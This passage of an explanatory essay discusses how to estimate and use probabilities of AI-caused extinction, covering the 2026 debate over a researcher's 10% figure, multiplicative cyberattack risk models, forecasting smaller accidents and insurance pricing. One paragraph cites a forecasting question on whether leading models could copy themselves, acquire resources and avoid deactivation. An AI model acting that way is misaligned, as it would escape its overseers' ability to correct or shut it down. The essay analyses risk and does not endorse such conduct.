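For a single choice that can't wait, the two 3% estimates have the same weight, because only the expected chance matters. An official can use the third aspect of confidence to decide whether to wait. In February 2025 it made sense to wait a few nights before planning a space mission, but the AI estimate could take decades to settle.

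The later project that brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI shows why. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that one question mattered to both camps: whether an independent evaluator would conclude by 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation. The sceptics said such a finding would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%, but they gave it only about a 1% chance. Without it, their estimate should fall only to about 0.09%, so they expected to learn almost nothing from the question.

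Confidence in an estimate also depends on the method. In the journal *Futures* in 2020, Beard, Rowe and Fox compared ten ways of estimating the probability of existential hazards for rigor, handling of uncertainty and usefulness to policy. They found no single best method, but complained that researchers often repeated numbers from poor applications of a method when better ones existed. Seth Baum replied in the same journal that the easier methods generally give worse results. He added that many decisions don't require a probability, and that analysts should start from the decision. His advice fits the break-even test, since an elaborate study is unnecessary if every plausible estimate lies on the same side of the threshold.

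### The argument of autumn 2026

Hubinger gave his estimate of more than 10% without any such statement of confidence. He was responding to Jacob Coxon, who had just left Anthropic and written that people building AI privately believe it could kill everyone. The News International's *Can we really prevent an AI extinction event?* (2026) reports that Coxon's post reached 156 million views. Much of the argument that followed was about whether Hubinger should have given a number.

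Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects that most people who hear "10%" from the head of alignment science at Anthropic will take it for an expert measurement. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, Gold sees no evidence behind the number. Gold accepts that such probabilities can help people compare and update their beliefs, but thinks researchers should warn the public without them.

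A warning in words can be too vague to compare with a numerical estimate. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quotes the researcher Paul Christiano as seeing "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". "Meaningful" could mean 1% or 30%, and the near term could mean one year or five, so readers can't tell whether Christiano agrees with Hubinger. Gold is probably right that many people took Hubinger's 10% for an expert measurement, but Hubinger could have prevented that by explaining where the number came from.

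Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, calls the figure "a hunch with a percent sign" and argues that averaging many baseless numbers only produces another baseless number. She also misreports the deadline as 2030, when Hubinger had said within the next decade. If the yearly risk were constant, a 10% risk over ten years would be only about 4% over the four years to 2030. Readers can catch this mistake only because Hubinger gave a number and a period, rather than just saying that he was very worried.

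Shendruk also complains that talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI is already causing. She cites a public database of more than 1,600 reported incidents, including scams and blackmail that used AI-generated images. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, agrees that the constant focus on extinction has made things worse. This is a reason to give present harms more attention, whatever the chance of extinction.

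Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, doubts that exchanging estimates is a good way to start a conversation about regulation. He retells a story about planners at a large mainframe manufacturer who carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power. Even if their forecast was right, it didn't help them, because they hadn't considered that people would get this power from laptops and game consoles. Similarly, a government that knew the risk from AI was exactly 3% would still need descriptions of how the disaster might happen in order to know what to defend against. But these descriptions can't replace the probability, since a government with ten frightening scenarios and a limited budget must decide which to prepare for first.

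In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) explains that he joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety because he didn't know how worried to be and the stakes were so high. He had noticed that his objections were the ones that occur to people first, and that those who had studied the subject had long-standing answers to them. He still hasn't settled on an estimate and doesn't claim that any particular view of the risk is right.

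Gowers also reasons that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they would save more than eight million lives on average. He must mean 0.1 percentage points, since eight million is about a thousandth of the world's population. How plausible this is depends on the size of the risk. If the risk is 10%, mathematicians need to remove a hundredth of it, but if it is 0.38%, they need to remove more than a quarter. His case for studying the problem holds either way, because research is fairly cheap and restricts nobody, but a treaty to slow down AI would have to meet a much higher standard.

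Narayanan and Kapoor did not respond directly to Hubinger's figure, according to The News International. But in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) admit that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions and that they underestimated how fast AI could improve in areas such as cybersecurity. They now call for urgent action against AI-enabled cyberattacks, although they "cannot yet be certain" that attackers will gain the advantage. So they accept acting before the evidence is conclusive, provided that the policy targets a specific, identifiable danger.

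### Estimates from components, smaller harms and insurers

Identifying a specific danger is also the first step towards a better estimate. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, complains that people skip this step in the public debate. He defines risk as the product of a hazard's probability and the value and vulnerability of what is exposed to it, and points out that "AI" is too vague to count as a hazard.

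Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built models for nine kinds of cyberattack. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attacks each one attempts per year, the probability that an attack succeeds and the damage it does. The researchers first estimated these factors without AI, from past cases and security data. Then they asked how the factors would change if attackers used AI systems with certain scores on standard tests. Here is an invented example:

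| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of attackers | 20 | 30 |
| Attacks per group per year | 5 | 8 |
| Probability of success | 10% | 15% |
| Damage per successful attack | $50 million | $60 million |
| Expected damage per year | $500 million | $2.16 billion |

No factor rises by more than 60%, yet the expected damage more than quadruples. If another analyst puts the damage at $4.32 billion, the two analysts can compare their tables and may find that they disagree only about whether there will be 30 groups or 60. They can then look for evidence about that. Two people who put the probability of extinction at 3% and 0.38% cannot locate their disagreement this way.

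Multiplication also compounds errors. If all four factors are twice as high as they should be, the product is 16 times too high. Murray and colleagues found that nine security experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems available at the time increased the estimated harm, but the researchers advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers yet. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, lists validation as an open question. Someone modelling extinction would lack even the starting data, since no one can look up how often such attacks succeeded before AI.

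Another approach is to forecast harms small enough to have happened before, or to happen soon. The AI models in AIRO, the Forecasting Research Institute's dashboard, make forecasts of this kind, and Harford thinks the smaller losses might be evidence about the larger ones. Suppose a reader thinks two groups are equally likely to be right: a worried group that puts the risk of an existential catastrophe at 20%, and a sceptical group that puts it at 0.12%. Suppose also that the worried group gives a 30% chance to an AI accident that kills a thousand people within five years, and the sceptics give it 5%. If the accident happens, the reader's estimate of the larger risk should rise from about 10% to 17%. If the accident doesn't happen, the estimate should fall to about 8.5%. This assumes that the group with the better forecast of the accident is also more likely to be right about the catastrophe.

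Estimating the larger risk directly from the smaller one, as astronomers do with asteroids, is much harder. Suppose AI accidents that kill at least a thousand people happen once a decade. If accidents become three times rarer with each tenfold increase in deaths, an accident that kills a tenth of humanity has about a 1.5% chance per century. If they become ten times rarer, the chance is about 0.001%. We could not tell from a handful of accidents which pattern is right, and the worst disasters might arise in a different way from the small ones.

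Forecasting questions also need careful wording. Narayanan and Kapoor mention a forecasting site where more than 1,300 people gave a combined 96% probability to "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. The question defined parity by exam results in mathematics, physics and computer science, and Narayanan and Kapoor consider that test far too weak to guide policy. Similarly, a question about deaths caused by AI has to specify how large a part the AI must have played for a death to count.

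Governments could also ask insurers for estimates. The US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. This would mainly help officials estimate the cost of a disaster, which they need for the break-even test along with the probability. Gabriel Weil, writing for the same publication, would go further and require AI developers to buy liability insurance. Insurers would then risk their own capital on their estimates, which would give them a strong reason not to exaggerate or understate the danger.

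That reason doesn't apply to losses larger than an insurer can pay. Suppose an insurer with $20 billion covers a developer that has a 1% chance each year of causing $5 billion of damage and a 0.1% chance of causing $5 trillion. The insurer's expected payout is $50 million for the smaller disaster and only $20 million for the larger one, because it can't pay more than it has. A premium that covered these expected payouts would be $70 million, less than 2% of the $5.05 billion in expected damage. No insurer would pay anything after human extinction, so a premium can't include that risk, and a government would still have to estimate it in some other way.
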